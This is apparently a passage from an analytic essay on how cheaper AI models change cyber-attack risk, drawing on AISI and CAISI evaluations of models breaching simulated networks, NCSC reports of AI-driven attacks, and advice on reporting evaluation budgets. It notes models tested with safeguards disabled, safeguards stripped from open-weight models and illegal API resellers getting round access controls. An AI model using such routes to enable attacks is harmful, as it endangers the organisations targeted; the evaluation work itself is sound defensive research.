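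This assumes that dangerous capabilities become cheaper as fast as benchmark performance in general. Some evidence comes from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the median cost of a solution as $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The models were released about two and a half months apart, so this 61 percent fall is faster than Epoch AI's average, but two models on one test can't establish a trend.

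Tokens were probably a small part of the cost of this evaluation. Twelve runs at $168 each cost about $2,000, whereas AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. It had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer, but the models solved it the first time AISI tested them. Cottier's conclusion that thorough evaluation is expensive holds here, but mainly because evaluators need to keep building harder tests.

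### Who can afford to misuse a model

A lower price lets more people use a dangerous capability and lets each person use it more often. The effect is greatest with open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor private copies, ban users or withdraw the model. Users can also remove many of its safeguards.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

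The open-weight models were also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $85 could run Opus 4.5 once or DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times. On tasks that both of these models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

But DeepSeek V4-Pro had a weakness similar to the near-top model's. It was comparable to Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks, but on The Last Ones it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus. Its price advantage therefore holds for short parts of an attack but is much less certain for a complete one.

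The trade publication CyberScoop reported in August 2026 that some researchers think smaller, cheaper models may be a greater threat than the top ones in the long run. Recent attacks give this view some support. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attackers who use software that lets AI agents search for and exploit weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a rise in such attacks since September. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models.

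The NCSC said of the attacks that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. But attackers could now work faster, search more thoroughly and keep going at little cost. A test only for new kinds of attack would have missed this change. Cheap models aren't the only possible cause, however, because the attack software had also become widely available.

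Defenders benefit from low prices too. The UK government spent £13,000 on tokens in a month to look for weaknesses across nine public organisations, or about £1,400 per organisation, and fixed all the critical ones it found. But Martin reports that David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC post, warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

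### Risks that depend on the top model

The main objection to worrying about cheap models is that the gravest risks may come only from the most capable ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so its lower price would not have helped anyone trying to break into that network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found a large difference in attacks on real software and hardware, with GPT-6 Astra succeeding on 39 percent of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on 17 percent. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

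The contrast was sharper for Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested whether it could turn known flaws in a web browser's software into working attacks. The most serious outcome was running code of the attacker's choice. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most capable models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

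Zero successes in 41 attempts don't prove that a model can't succeed. A model with a 7 percent success rate would fail all 41 attempts in about one test out of 20, and someone who could afford hundreds of attempts would eventually succeed. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. If its true success rate is 10 percent, ten attempts have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success, which is similar to a single attempt by the best models, which succeeded in six or seven runs out of ten. Repeated attempts can therefore make up for a low success rate, but only if the model can do the task at all.

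Price may also be a less important barrier than safeguards on access, since most criminals can already afford a solution to Zero Energy at a median of $168. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to get prohibited cyber help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. These measures don't protect against open-weight models, which Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes as already extremely useful for offensive tasks. The illegal resellers that the NCSC mentioned also weaken controls on who can use closed models.

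A lack of skill or equipment can be a larger obstacle than the cost of tokens. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC expected only highly capable states with enough money, data and expertise to use the full potential of AI in advanced cyber operations. It expected most other groups to adapt commercial and open-source models.

Suppose a harmful project needs $100,000 of skilled labour and equipment and $10,000 of tokens. Cutting the cost of tokens to $100 would reduce the total by only 9 percent. A more capable model that removed the need for half of the labour and equipment would save about five times as much. For projects like this, a higher score is more worrying than a lower price. Price matters much more for attacks that need little besides a model and freely available software.

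### What a safety test should report about spending

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats a success rate as a measurement of a model under stated conditions, including the budget and the software around it, and reports the tokens and dollars each run actually used. A limit of 50 million tokens doesn't mean that a model spent 50 million, since it may have stopped early. Besides the settings, token counts and prices that any benchmark report has to give, a report on a dangerous capability needs to state:

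- any limits on turns, time and money for each attempt, as well as on tokens
- the success rate at several budgets, and whether it was still rising at the largest one
- how many failed attempts ended because they reached a limit
- whether the model could retry a task, and how many times
- whether the safeguards were on or off

Evaluators can report results at several budgets from a single test. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) evaluates security agents by running them up to a fixed cost limit without telling them what it is. The evaluators can then count how many agents had succeeded by the time each had spent a given smaller amount. An agent that was told its budget might pace itself differently, so this method works best when the limit is hidden.

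Irregular also recommends calculating the cost per success, which is cost-of-pass under another name. An invented test with 100 attempts shows why the limit matters:

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| $10 | 25 | $850 | $34 |
| $50 | 30 | $3,750 | $125 |

With a $1 limit, almost every attempt stops too soon, and with a $50 limit, most of the money goes to attempts that were never going to work. AISI and Irregular also found that the cost per success falls and then rises as the limit increases. Reporting only the results at $50 would make the capability look nearly four times as expensive as it is for someone who stops at $10, but reporting only the results at $10 would miss the five successes that needed more money.
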